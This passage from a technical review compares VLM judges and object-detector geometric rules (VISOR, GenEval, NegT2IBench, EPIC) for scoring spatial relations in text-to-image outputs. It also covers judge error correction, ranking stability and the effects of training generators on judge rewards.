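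Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, applied the idea to four much stronger judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. To build their benchmark, called Focus, they had an image generator draw pictures for 750 prompts. A VLM then wrote an instruction for introducing one error, such as moving a cup from the top of a table to underneath it, and the generator edited the picture to match. People checked every edit and kept 1,844 that should lower a picture's score and 519 that should not.

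When the judges scored one picture at a time, they gave the damaged picture the same score as the original in 32% to 56% of cases, depending on the judge and the instructions. Asking for separate scores on aspects such as accuracy and completeness reduced the share of missed errors. When the judges saw both pictures and had to choose the better one, they failed to pick the original in 18% to 36% of cases.

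With the simplest instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed for 54% of the damaged pictures, but also for 45% of those with harmless edits. For the other three judges, the gap was 9 to 14 percentage points. Khan and colleagues count any change of score as a detection, so many of their detections may be ordinary variation in the judge's scores.

Comparing two pictures has a similar drawback. When shown an original and a harmless edit, the judges called them equally good only 11% to 35% of the time. They could be responding to slight traces of editing, which would also help them pick the original over a damaged picture. Khan and colleagues recommend comparison as the most reliable method, and judges do miss fewer errors with it, but they also find differences that shouldn't matter.

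Khan and colleagues don't report how many of the 86 changes of position in Focus the judges caught. They give results only for broader groups, and the group that includes positions also covers wrong objects, colours and sizes. The judges did worse on another group, violations of physics and common sense, such as shadows that point towards the light. The study is therefore good evidence that strong VLMs overlook clear errors when they rate a whole picture, but weak evidence about how well they judge "left of" in particular.

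The paper also found that more reasoning before the verdict didn't consistently help. When judges scored single pictures, a medium amount worked best and a high amount did worse. The judges' written explanations sometimes mentioned the error even though the score stayed the same, so reading the explanations catches a few more errors.

### Stronger judges on varied prompts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniGenBench++*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with element questions on prompts that range from posters to film scenes. They drew 1,200 items from the output of ten generators. Each item had a prompt, a picture and one requirement. Five people judged every item without seeing Gemini's verdict.

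Gemini agreed with the majority on 86% of items, with a kappa of 0.53. GPT-5.6 did slightly better on the same items, at 87% and 0.56, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached only 76% and 0.21. A single person, compared with the other four, agreed on 94.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.78. Strong commercial judges therefore agreed clearly less well than people did on these prompts, although an open model matched people on the short templates of NegT2IBench.

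The researchers sorted the 168 disagreements between Gemini and people by cause. In 48 cases the requirement combined several conditions or involved logic, and in 41 the difficulty was a spatial relation, another relation or an action. Together these make up 53% of the disagreements. The results by topic don't support reading this as a serious weakness in judging positions.

| Topic (120 items each) | Gemini agrees with people | Kappa | Agreement between pairs of people |
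|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as colour and shape | 89.2% | 0.632 | 93% |
| Layout: positions in two and three dimensions | 88.3% | 0.611 | 92% |
| Actions | 86.7% | 0.555 | 90% |
| Relationships, such as comparison and containment | 83.3% | 0.444 | 88% |
| Logical reasoning | 80.0% | 0.356 | 86% |

Layout was among Gemini's better topics, nearly level with attributes. The 120 layout items account for about 14 of the 168 disagreements, slightly less than their share of the test. Gemini did noticeably worse on the relationships category, which covers comparisons between objects, similarity and whether one thing contains another. This fits the NegT2IBench results, where judges came close to people on direction but not on relative size.

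Gemini, GPT-5.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B all wrongly accepted violated items at a much higher rate than they wrongly rejected satisfied ones. The scores that Wang and colleagues publish for each generator imply that people found 992 items satisfied and 208 violated. Gemini rejected 95 of the satisfied items (about 10%) and accepted 73 of the violated ones (about 35%). GPT-5.6 accepted about 33% of the violated items, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B about 62%. Wang and colleagues describe Gemini as moderately conservative because its wrong rejections outnumber its wrong acceptances, but those counts don't adjust for the much larger number of satisfied items.

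### Which verdicts are reliable now

Among the open models in these studies, Qwen3-VL-32B is the safest choice as a judge, and the 8-billion-parameter version is nearly as good. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are usable on varied prompts, although each accepts about a third of the elements that people find wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mPLUG and VQAScore's original model are no longer good enough to judge relations, and studies that relied on them deserve some caution. GPT-6 Astra would probably do better, given its lead on spatial tests with photographs, but none of the studies tested a judge that new.

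The evidence supports asking a separate, positively worded question about each object and each relation, and passing a picture only if all the answers are right. Questions containing "not" are unreliable with every judge tested. An overall rating of a single picture is also unreliable for catching a misplaced object.

The evidence that judges agree with people is strongest for left, right, above and below. On these relations, a good judge using element questions matches the majority about as closely as a person does, and Gemini's results on layout are consistent with this. Results for depth look similar in NegT2IBench, on the same small number of pictures. People disagree about nearness, which limits how closely a judge can match them, and Qwen3-VL-32B was still some way below that limit. Judges are unreliable on relative size, even though people agree well about it.

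Agreement with people on support and containment is harder to assess, because NegT2IBench leaves out contact between objects, and Wang and colleagues report containment only together with other relationships. None of these studies gives a separate agreement figure for which way an object is facing. Since the VLMs in LRR-Bench were close to chance on that question, a judge's verdicts on it should count for very little until someone has checked them against people's judgments.

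## Measuring positions with object detectors instead of asking

A vision-language model that judges a generated image by answering questions can recognise a mug and a knife but still get their spatial relation wrong. An alternative is to use a model only to find the objects, then calculate the relation from their positions. An object detector marks each object with a box, or with a mask that follows its outline. A program then finds the centre of each box or mask and compares the two centres using a fixed geometric rule.

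### VISOR: drawing the objects and placing them

Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation*, introduced a measure of this kind called VISOR. In image coordinates, x grows to the right and y grows downwards. If the centres of objects A and B are (x_A, y_A) and (x_B, y_B), the rule is:

- A is left of B if x_A < x_B, and right of B if x_A > x_B.
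- A is above B if y_A < y_B, and below B if y_A > y_B.

A picture scores 1 if the detector finds both objects and the requested relation holds, and 0 otherwise. VISOR is the average over all pictures. Its conditional version counts only the pictures that contain both objects:

VISOR_cond = P(requested relation holds | both objects are present)

Multiplying VISOR_cond by the share of pictures with both objects gives VISOR, so the two factors separate drawing the objects from placing them.

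Gokhale and colleagues wrote 25,280 prompts, which cover every pair of COCO's 80 object classes in all four directions and in both orders. They made four pictures per prompt with each generator. The table shows four of the generators they tested.

| Generator | Both objects present | VISOR_cond | VISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 3.4% | 59.1% | 2.0% |
| CogView2 | 18.5% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.8% | 63.2% | 30.3% |
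| DALL-E 2 | 63.9% | 59.3% | 37.9% |

DALL-E 2's VISOR is three times CogView2's, but only because DALL-E 2 draws both objects more often. When both appear, it places them correctly less often than CogView2 does. Under this rule, any two centres satisfy either "left" or "right", and either "above" or "below", so random placement would give a VISOR_cond of about 50%, and none of these generators scores much higher.

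Three people also judged each of 4,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of four generators. Their judgments matched the VISOR score on 77% to 89% of pictures, depending on the generator. For the conditional version, the match was 75% to 77%. The first range is higher partly because many pictures lacked an object, which makes them wrong regardless of position.

The rule can also assign a spatial relation when it shouldn't, because the two objects have merged into one. People said this had happened in 32% of DALL-E 2's pictures, such as one of a bicycle with a clock for a wheel. If the detector finds both objects in such a picture, VISOR counts even the smallest offset between their centres as a relation.

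### GenEval's margin, and a suitcase under a table

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, and 100 of them ask for one object left of, right of, above or below another. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO photographs, finds the objects and draws a box around each. GenEval adds a requirement that the centres of the two boxes be a minimum distance apart, which grows with the size of the boxes. If they are closer, the program reports no relation and the picture fails.

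Elfatairy and colleagues adapted this rule for NegT2IBench and published it as a formula. Let o be the offset from the centre of B to the centre of A, and let w and h be the objects' widths and heights. The program shortens the offset along each axis by a margin, then divides by the original distance:

e = sign(o) × max( |o| − m (w_A + w_B, h_A + h_B), 0 )

(d_x, d_y) = e / ‖o‖

A is left of B if d_x is below −t, and right of B if d_x is above t. The vertical test works the same way with d_y. Elfatairy and colleagues set m to 0.075 and t to 0.45.

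In an invented example, a picture for the prompt "a mug to the left of a knife" is 1,000 pixels on each side. The mug's box is 200 pixels wide and 200 high, centred at (250, 550). The knife's box is 100 wide and 400 high, centred at (650, 500).

- The offset from knife to mug is (−400, 50), a distance of 403 pixels.
- The margins are 0.075 × 300 = 22.5 pixels across and 0.075 × 600 = 45 pixels down.
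- The shortened offset is (−377.5, 5), which gives d_x = −0.94 and d_y = 0.01.

The mug is therefore left of the knife, and neither above nor below it. Under VISOR's rule, the mug would also count as "below" the knife, because its centre is 50 pixels lower than the knife's.

The margin causes trouble when one object belongs inside the other's box. The GenEval 2 paper (Kamath et al.) gives the example of a suitcase under a table. Suppose the table's box is 600 pixels wide and 400 high, centred at (500, 500), and includes the empty space between the legs. The suitcase stands in that space, and its box is 160 wide and 200 high, centred at (500, 580).

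The offset is 80 pixels straight down. Subtracting the margin of 0.075 × 600 = 45 pixels leaves 35, so d_y is 35 / 80 = 0.44. This is just under the threshold of 0.45, so a correct picture fails. With the stricter values that Elfatairy and colleagues used in an earlier version (m = 0.10 and t = 0.50), d_y would be 0.25.

Masks solve this problem. If the tabletop is 40 pixels thick and the two visible legs are each 20 pixels wide, most of the table's pixels are near the top, and their average y-coordinate is about 395. The offset is now 185 pixels, d_y rises to 0.76, and the picture passes. This is a good reason to use mask centres, as NegT2IBench does. A margin guards against meaningless offsets but also rejects some correct pictures. VISOR's simpler rule would have passed this one even without masks, since 580 is greater than 500.

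### How far GenEval's scores moved from people's

At its release, GenEval's verdicts agreed well with people's. Ghosh and colleagues collected five annotations for each of 1,200 pictures from two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and a search of web images. GenEval's verdict matched people's on 83% of pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 pictures where all five people agreed, GenEval's verdict matched theirs 91% of the time.

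The study couldn't reliably show how often the position rule rejects correct arrangements, because so few of the pictures had one. By GenEval's own measure, only 13% of IF-XL's position pictures and 7% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's were correct.

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a large audit of GenEval. They ran all 553 of its prompts through eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. For six of these, they also ran longer versions of the prompts, because developers now often have a language model expand a prompt before the generator draws it. Three people checked each picture, for a total of 23,226 annotations. They answered separate questions about whether the picture matched the prompt and about its quality, so that ugly pictures would not count as wrong. All three agreed on 85.1% of pictures, and the majority decided the rest.

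| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, longer prompts | People, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
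| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

For the two oldest generators, GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the score people gave. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 17.7 points too low. People gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores of at least 94.8 when the models received the longer prompts, so GenEval's prompts had become too easy to distinguish between them. GenEval's own scores were lower, which made it look as if the models still had room to improve.

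Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to benchmark drift, in which newer pictures look less and less like those the detector can handle. Their example is the Bagel dining table mentioned earlier, which looks unlike the tables in COCO. The detector found the table in a picture by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 0.91 confidence. In Bagel's picture, it reported a bench with 0.86 confidence and no table, so the picture failed GenEval.

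The detector's changing accuracy may not be the only cause, however. The 83% at release is agreement on individual pictures, whereas 75.4 and 93.1 are overall scores, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. A judge that always accepted 80% of correct pictures and 19% of wrong ones would score Stable Diffusion 2.1 at about 45 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at about 76, close to GenEval's actual scores for both. As generators improve, there are fewer wrong pictures to accept by mistake and more correct ones to reject, so the gap grows even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues' original results already showed such a gap, with IF-XL scoring 61 on GenEval and 72 from human raters.

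Constant error rates can't fully explain the audit's results, though. With the longer prompts, people scored Flux.1-dev and Qwen-Image almost equally, at 95.3 and 94.8, but their GenEval scores were 79.6 and 87.2. The detector must have rejected correct pictures by Flux.1-dev more often. Flux.1-dev is the older of the two, so the difference depends on how a generator's pictures look, not just on when it was released.

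#### The pictures GenEval rejects

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) examined GenEval's rejections. Its method checks a generated picture against each requirement in the prompt, then edits it or generates a new one until every check passes. GenEval rejected 227 of the final pictures. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge those 227, it accepted 190 (84%), including 32 of the 36 rejected on position prompts and all 16 rejected on prompts that only asked for two objects.

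The published examples suggest that the errors often came from the detector missing an object, not from the geometric rule. GenEval failed the image for "a toothbrush below a pizza" because the detector found no toothbrush, and the one for "a cake below a baseball bat" because it found no bat. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, EPIC's score on position prompts would rise from 91% to 99%.

This is weaker evidence than the human audit. GPT-5.5 is itself a VLM judge, and such judges tend to be too lenient. The researchers also gave it only the pictures GenEval had rejected, so the result can't show how many wrong pictures GenEval had passed. EPIC's final pictures had usually passed its own automatic checks, so real mistakes are rarer among them than in a generator's ordinary output.

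#### The human study for GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a harder replacement for GenEval, scored with Soft-TIFA instead of an object detector. Half of its 40 object classes come from outside COCO, and its relations include "in front of" and "behind". In the human study, one person checked each picture, after a trial in which three people all agreed on 91% of 200 items.

Qwen-Image nearly always drew the right objects but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. Even with longer prompts, it satisfied every element in 35.8% of pictures, the best result of the eight generators.

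### Newer detectors and better rules

GenEval's detector and rules can be replaced, so its drift doesn't show that measuring positions is a bad method. NegT2IBench uses a newer detector, RF-DETR, with SAM 2 to refine the masks and Depth Anything V2 to estimate depth. It applies a separate rule to each kind of relation. Below, g is the smallest gap between the two masks, and R is the average radius of two circles with the same areas as the masks.

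| Relation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Left, right, above, below | The formula above, with mask centres |
| Near, far | Near if g is less than 0.75 R, otherwise far |
| Bigger, smaller | One mask has over 5% more area |
| Taller, shorter | One mask is over 5% taller |
| In front, behind | Estimated depths differ by at least 0.05 + 0.10 g/R of the picture's depth range |

The depth rule compares only the parts of the two objects that face each other. If the objects touch, their depths must differ by 5% of the range. If they are one radius apart, the difference must be 15%, because depth estimates are less reliable evidence about objects far from each other.

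This method reached a kappa of 0.720 on NegT2IBench's 600 labelled pictures. Of the eight VQA judges, only Qwen3-VL-32B with element questions scored higher, at 0.743. Kendall's tau shows where each approach does better.

| Category | Detector-based rules | Qwen3-VL-32B, element questions | One person against two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Nearness | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
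| Relative size | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Depth | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

With 100 pictures per category, most of these differences are too small to mean much. The largest is on relative size, where Qwen3-VL-32B is also furthest behind people. A plausible explanation is that the rule counts pixels, so the usual sizes of objects such as cups and buses don't affect its result. But because it measures only size in the picture, it can count a nearby cup as bigger than a distant bus.

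Updating the relation rules made more difference than changing the detector. Elfatairy and colleagues compared versions of their method on 140 pictures with clear human verdicts. With refined masks and the old rules, replacing an older detector with RF-DETR raised kappa from 0.557 to 0.564. Also updating the rules raised it to 0.732. But the researchers had used the same 140 pictures to choose the new thresholds, and these pictures are among the 600 in the main comparison, so the figure of 0.720 from that comparison is probably a little too favourable.

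The method is also worse than the best VQA judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, on individual objects and positive statements, with a kappa of 0.643 against 0.763. Both rejected about 4% of satisfied items, but the detector-based method accepted 34% of violated ones, compared with 19% for Qwen3-VL-32B. This may be partly because NegT2IBench counts an object as present at a confidence of 0.03, whereas GenEval requires 0.3. A low threshold helps the detector find objects that look unfamiliar, such as Bagel's table, but also causes false detections.

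EPIC errs in the other direction. It finds objects with SAM 3, a detector that accepts any object name as text, and gives each relation a score from 0 to 1. Relations scoring below 0.60 don't pass. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check 433 of these spatial decisions. Precision was 94.3%, but recall was only 57.9%, so EPIC failed to confirm about two in five correct relations. This strictness leads EPIC to make extra attempts at drawing a picture, and in a benchmark it would make a generator look much worse than it is.

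### Measuring compared with asking

| | Measuring with a detector | Asking a VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Those with a written geometric rule | Any that a question can describe |
| Object classes | Often COCO's 80, but newer detectors accept any name | Any name, with uneven accuracy |
| Wording | No effect once a program has identified the objects and relation | Can change the verdict |
| Memory | 6.3 GiB for NegT2IBench | 16.8 GiB for Qwen3-VL-8B, 62.8 GiB for the 32B version |
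| Time per picture | 0.78 seconds | 0.49 and 0.99 seconds |
| Drift | Large for GenEval | Found for VQAScore, smaller for Soft-TIFA |

Geometric rules work best for left, right, above and below from the viewer's position, and less well for containment and contact, which NegT2IBench leaves out. EPIC's rule for "inside" depends on how much of one object's bounding box lies within the other's and whether its centre does, so a cat in front of a large cardboard box could get full marks for being inside it. For "on", EPIC compares the bottom edge of the upper object with the surface below it, column by column, and looks for contact within 2% of the picture's height. This is more convincing than comparing bounding boxes, but a flat picture can still make two separate objects appear to touch. None of these methods has a rule for which way an object faces, and the centres of two bounding boxes can't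 show which side is a chair's own left.

**Object classes.** A detector with a fixed list of object classes can't check prompts about other objects. Ghosh and colleagues note that GenEval can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands. VISOR avoided a fixed list by using OWL-ViT, which accepts any object name, and EPIC does the same with SAM 3. These detectors can still fail to recognise an object they accept by name. In the same check by GPT-5.6 Sol, EPIC confirmed only 55% of the objects that were present, though the sample was just 30 decisions.

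A geometric rule avoids the mistakes VQA judges can make when reading a question. All eight VQA judges in NegT2IBench agreed less with people when the questions contained a negation. But a program must first extract the objects and relations from the prompt, and it can make mistakes. EPIC uses a VLM for this step, and according to GPT-5.6 Sol, the output covered every requirement in 97.6% of GenEval 2's templated prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench's more varied prompts. NegT2IBench avoids this problem because its prompts come with lists of their objects and relations.

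NegT2IBench's detector-based method needs much less memory than a VQA judge with similar accuracy, but it isn't always faster. Qwen3-VL-8B took 0.49 seconds per picture to answer the benchmark's average of 4.66 questions. Its time grows with each extra question, while the detector runs once per picture.

Both approaches can drift, or lose accuracy over time, because they depend on models trained on older images. NegT2IBench uses public models and fixed rules, so other researchers can reproduce its scores and replace outdated parts. Kamath and colleagues recommend open VLMs as judges for a similar reason, since a company can change or withdraw a commercial model such as GPT-4o. Neither precaution shows when a judge has become inaccurate. GenEval's code and detector were public throughout, but only new human labels showed that its scores were up to 17.7 points too low.

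For simple directions, the choice between a detector and a VLM may matter less than these differences suggest. When Mun and colleagues replaced EPIC's detector-based checks with VLM checks and scored the final images with Soft-TIFA, the position score fell only from 81.1% to 79.8%, while the counting score fell from 85.0% to 78.0%.

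## What judge errors do to scores, rankings and training

A judge, whether a VLM or an object detector, raises a generator's score when it wrongly accepts an image and lowers the score when it wrongly rejects one. The GenEval results suggest that the balance between these errors shifts as generators improve.

### From the true score to the reported one

The formula given earlier for a single object class also works for whole pictures. If p is the true share of correct pictures, r the judge's recall and s its specificity, then

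reported score = r p + (1 − s)(1 − p).

Qwen3-VL-32B, the best VQA judge in NegT2IBench, provides real values. It accepted 169 of the 206 pictures that people passed and rejected 362 of the 394 that they failed, so its recall is 82.0% and its specificity 91.9%. With 34.3% of the pictures truly correct, the reported score is

0.820 × 0.343 + 0.081 × 0.657 = 0.335.

Here the errors nearly cancel, as noted earlier. If a better generator got 90% of its pictures right and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the result would be much further off:

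0.820 × 0.90 + 0.081 × 0.10 = 0.746.

The table applies the formula to four judges, using the counts that Elfatairy and colleagues published.

| Judge | Reported when 10% are correct | When 34.3% are correct | When 90% are correct | A true gap of 10 points shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.5% | 33.5% | 74.6% | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 19.2% | 36.2% | 75.1% | 7.0 |
| VQAScore's model | 20.7% | 32.7% | 60.1% | 4.9 |
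| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 24.5% | 51.9% | 4.9 |

VQAScore's model gives almost the right total on the original 600 pictures, even though it disagrees with people far more often than Qwen3-VL-32B does. Getting the total right on one set of pictures is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

All four judges also make generators look more alike than they are, because the measured difference between two generators is the true difference multiplied by r + s − 1. The ranking stays correct as long as the judge has the same error rates for both generators.

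### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives the true share:

p = (reported score − (1 − s)) / (r + s − 1).

For the better generator above, this is (0.746 − 0.081) / 0.739 = 0.90. The division also magnifies any sampling error in the reported score, by a factor of 1.35 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.6 for mPLUG. Uncertainty about r and s adds further error.

The correction works only if r and s apply to the pictures being judged, and they can vary with the kind of statement. Qwen3-VL-32B accepts 95.7% of satisfied items and rejects 81.4% of violated ones when the items are objects and positive statements. For negated statements, the figures are 80.7% and 80.0%. If a generator satisfies 80% of the negated statements in its prompts, the judge would report 68.6%, and a correction based on the rates for positive items would lower that to 64.8%, further from the true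 80%. The same problem can arise if the error rates were measured on mugs but most of the prompts are about scissors.

A judge's error rates can also differ between generators. For UniGenBench++, Wang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments with people's on 120 requirements for each of ten generators, four of which are in the table. The last column shows Gemini's scores corrected for its overall error rates in that comparison, which were about 10% on satisfied requirements and about 35% on violated ones.

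| Generator | People | Gemini | Gemini, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 103.8% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 87.5% | 82.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 80.8% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| SDXL | 60.8% | 60.0% | 45.0% |

The correction makes the scores for FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image more accurate, but it gives GPT-4o-1.5 an impossible score and puts SDXL almost 16 points too low. With only 120 requirements per generator, chance could account for several points, but probably not for the whole pattern. SDXL is an older generator, and Gemini may reject a larger share of its mistakes than average because they are so obvious.

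### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

A safer method doesn't assume that error rates carry over from one generator to another. The judge scores all of a generator's pictures, and people label a random sample of them. The estimate is then

p = H + w (J_all − J_sample),

where H is the share of the sample that people pass, J_sample is the share of the same sample that the judge passes, and J_all is the share of all the pictures that the judge passes. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy pictures, J_sample will tend to be higher than J_all, and the formula lowers the estimate. With w = 1, this is a simple case of what statisticians call prediction-powered inference.

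In an invented example, people pass 88% of 200 sampled pictures. The judge passes 72% of the same pictures (J_sample) and 75% of the full set of 5,000 (J_all). With w = 0.35, the estimate is 0.88 + 0.35 × (0.75 − 0.72), or about 89%. The judge's strictness doesn't bias the estimate, because it affects J_all and J_sample equally.

The best weight w is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and people's, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. With Qwen3-VL-32B's error rates and a very large set of judged pictures, the best weight is about 0.75 when 34.3% of the pictures are correct, and the method needs 45% as many human labels as an estimate from labels alone. When 90% are correct, the best weight falls to 0.35 and the method needs 74% as many labels, so a judge saves more human work on generators that often fail. Giving the judge full weight in the 90% case would make the estimate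 less certain than ignoring the judge.

### Errors that voting can't remove

Asking a judge the same question several times reduces random error. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in its benchmark, SpatialGenEval, which has 1,230 long prompts and ten multiple-choice questions about each picture. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers every question five times, and the picture gets credit for a question only if at least four of the answers are right.

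A judge that picks the right answer 90% of the time, independently in each round, passes this test 92% of the time. At 60% per round, it passes only 34% of the time. The rule thus turns most uncertain answers into failures, which makes scores more stable but lower. It also lowers the chance level. The study's baseline is 20%, the chance that a single random guess among the five options is right, but random guesses in all five rounds would earn credit only 0.7% of the time.

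Voting doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time. If a VLM always assumes a table is in front of a chair because tables usually are, it will give the same wrong answer in all five rounds. Measured against people's answers to the questions for 200 pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's balanced accuracy (an average that gives each kind of answer equal weight) was 87.0% on objects and attributes. It was 76.5% on position, orientation and layout, and 73.3% on comparison, proximity and occlusion.

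A second judge can reveal the first one's consistent errors if it doesn't share them. Wang, Hu and colleagues rescored five generators with GPT-4o and got the same order. Qwen-Image came first, so the result is also evidence that the Qwen judge didn't favour a generator from its own developer. But the scores ranged from about 50% to 61%, and two judges that both overlook wrong positions could still agree on the order.

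Judges' independence matters more than their number. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 300,000 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts to give researchers a judge they can run on their own computers. It agrees with people about as well as Gemini does, with a kappa of 0.57 against 0.53. But agreement between the two models is weak evidence that either is right, because the new model's training data included Gemini's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

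When a judge compares two pictures, it may favour whichever comes first. Voting wouldn't remove this bias if the pictures stayed in the same order. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare each pair once in each order, then combines the two verdicts into a win for one picture or a tie.

### How stable the rankings are

UniGenBench++ shows that a ranking can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. On the 1,200 requirements that people checked, Gemini's ranking of the ten generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). The top three places were identical. The largest difference was for FLUX.2-dev, which people ranked fourth and Gemini ranked sixth.

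| Judge | Kappa with people, single requirements | Spearman correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.21 | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranked the generators well despite its poor verdicts. The generators' true scores run from 60.8% to 94.2%, and differences that large are easy to detect. A high rank correlation over such a range doesn't show that a judge can correctly rank two generators whose scores are a few points apart.

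Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 write 150 new prompt pairs in English and Chinese. When GPT-5.6 judged the pictures too, so that Gemini had no part, the ranking still correlated at 0.92 with the original. The result therefore doesn't depend much on a particular company's model writing the test.

Confidence intervals on a leaderboard usually leave out the judge's errors. Wang and colleagues resampled the benchmark's prompts 10,000 times and recalculated the rankings of ten leading generators. Imagen-4.0-Ultra came fourth in at least 95% of the resamples, while FLUX.2-dev came fifth or sixth. In the human check, however, people scored FLUX.2-dev higher, at 87.5% to 85.8%. The difference is only two requirements out of 120, too small to prove the leaderboard wrong. Resampling measures how much the rankings depend on the choice of prompts, but it can't measure any bias Gemini, the judge,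 may have against FLUX.2-dev's pictures, because Gemini judges every resample.

#### How many human labels a ranking needs

To find the smallest useful human check, Wang and colleagues drew 500 random subsets of each size from their 1,200 labelled requirements and ranked the ten generators using each subset.

| Labelled requirements | Mean correlation with the full human ranking | Range of the middle 95% |
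|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.13–0.91 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.39–0.94 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 0.62–0.97 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.99 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.99 |

They recommend 600 to 800 requirements, each judged by five people, for a total of 3,000 to 4,000 answers. The correlations for the larger subsets are somewhat inflated because each subset is part of the full sample it is compared with.

This number also applies only to ranking ten generators whose scores are far apart. At 600 requirements, each generator has only 60, spread over ten topics, so about six test layout. That is far too few to measure how well a judge handles "left of" for any one generator.

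### What happens when a generator trains on the judge's score

Developers also use judges to improve generators, either by training on the judge's scores or by keeping only the pictures it accepts. The judge's errors then affect which pictures the generator learns to make. For small changes in p, r and s, the reported score changes by

(r + s − 1) × change in p + p × change in r − (1 − p) × change in s.

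The generator has improved only if p, the share of its pictures that are correct, has risen. The score also rises if the generator moves towards a style in which the judge accepts more of the correct pictures, or if its mistakes become harder for the judge to detect. For example, suppose half of a generator's pictures are correct both before and after training. If the judge's recall rises from 82% to 90% and its specificity falls from 92% to 70%, the reported score rises from 45% to 60% even though the generator has not improved.

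Selecting pictures with a judge has a similar effect. Suppose a generator gets a difficult relation right 10% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B, with the error rates above, chooses which pictures to keep. About 53% of the kept pictures will be correct, which is a large improvement, but the same judge would score them at 100%.

One spatial training set has this kind of circularity. Wang, Hu and colleagues built it from the pictures of 14 generators that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had scored above 50%. Extra training on those pictures raised the scores that the same judge gave three generators by 4.2 to 5.7 points. Some of the gain may be real, but part could come from the generators learning to make pictures that this judge tends to accept.

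#### Rewards based on measured positions

*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning with several different reward models, keeping the prompts and training settings the same. In this kind of training, the generator draws a group of pictures for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the generator learns to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The paper then tested the trained generators with GenEval's detector and a set of specialised models.

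| Reward | GenEval, all prompts | GenEval, positions | Complex relations | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67% | 28% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61% | 24% | 30% | 12% |
| ImageReward | 80% | 70% | 32% | 11% |
| UnifiedReward | 89% | 81% | 40% | 12% |
| SpatialReward | 95% | 98% | 43% | 26% |

Training on Qwen2.5-VL's scores made the generator worse on GenEval, and its score on prompts for two objects fell from 79% to 58%. Its scores on complex relations and orientation rose. The generator could have exploited a lenient judge, or the reward could have been too noisy for the generator to learn much from it.

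SpatialReward replaces most of the VLM's general impression with measurements. A language model first turns the prompt into a list of required objects, attributes and relations. Detectors then check the objects, and each check has its own formula. If the prompt asks for N objects and the detector finds M, the count reward is

exp(−|M − N|),

so three monkeys instead of four earn 0.37. Orientation earns 1 if the measured angle is close enough to the requested one, and 0 otherwise. The depth reward falls as the order of objects from front to back departs from the requested order. Finally, Qwen2.5-VL receives the boxes and the results of these checks and scores each relation. The total reward also subtracts points for things that the prompt excludes.

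Leaving out the detectors reduced GenEval accuracy after training the most, from 95.2% to 70.3%. Accuracy was 94.2% without the VLM's step-by-step reasoning and 90.5% without the penalties, which Zhou and colleagues credit with making the reward harder to exploit.

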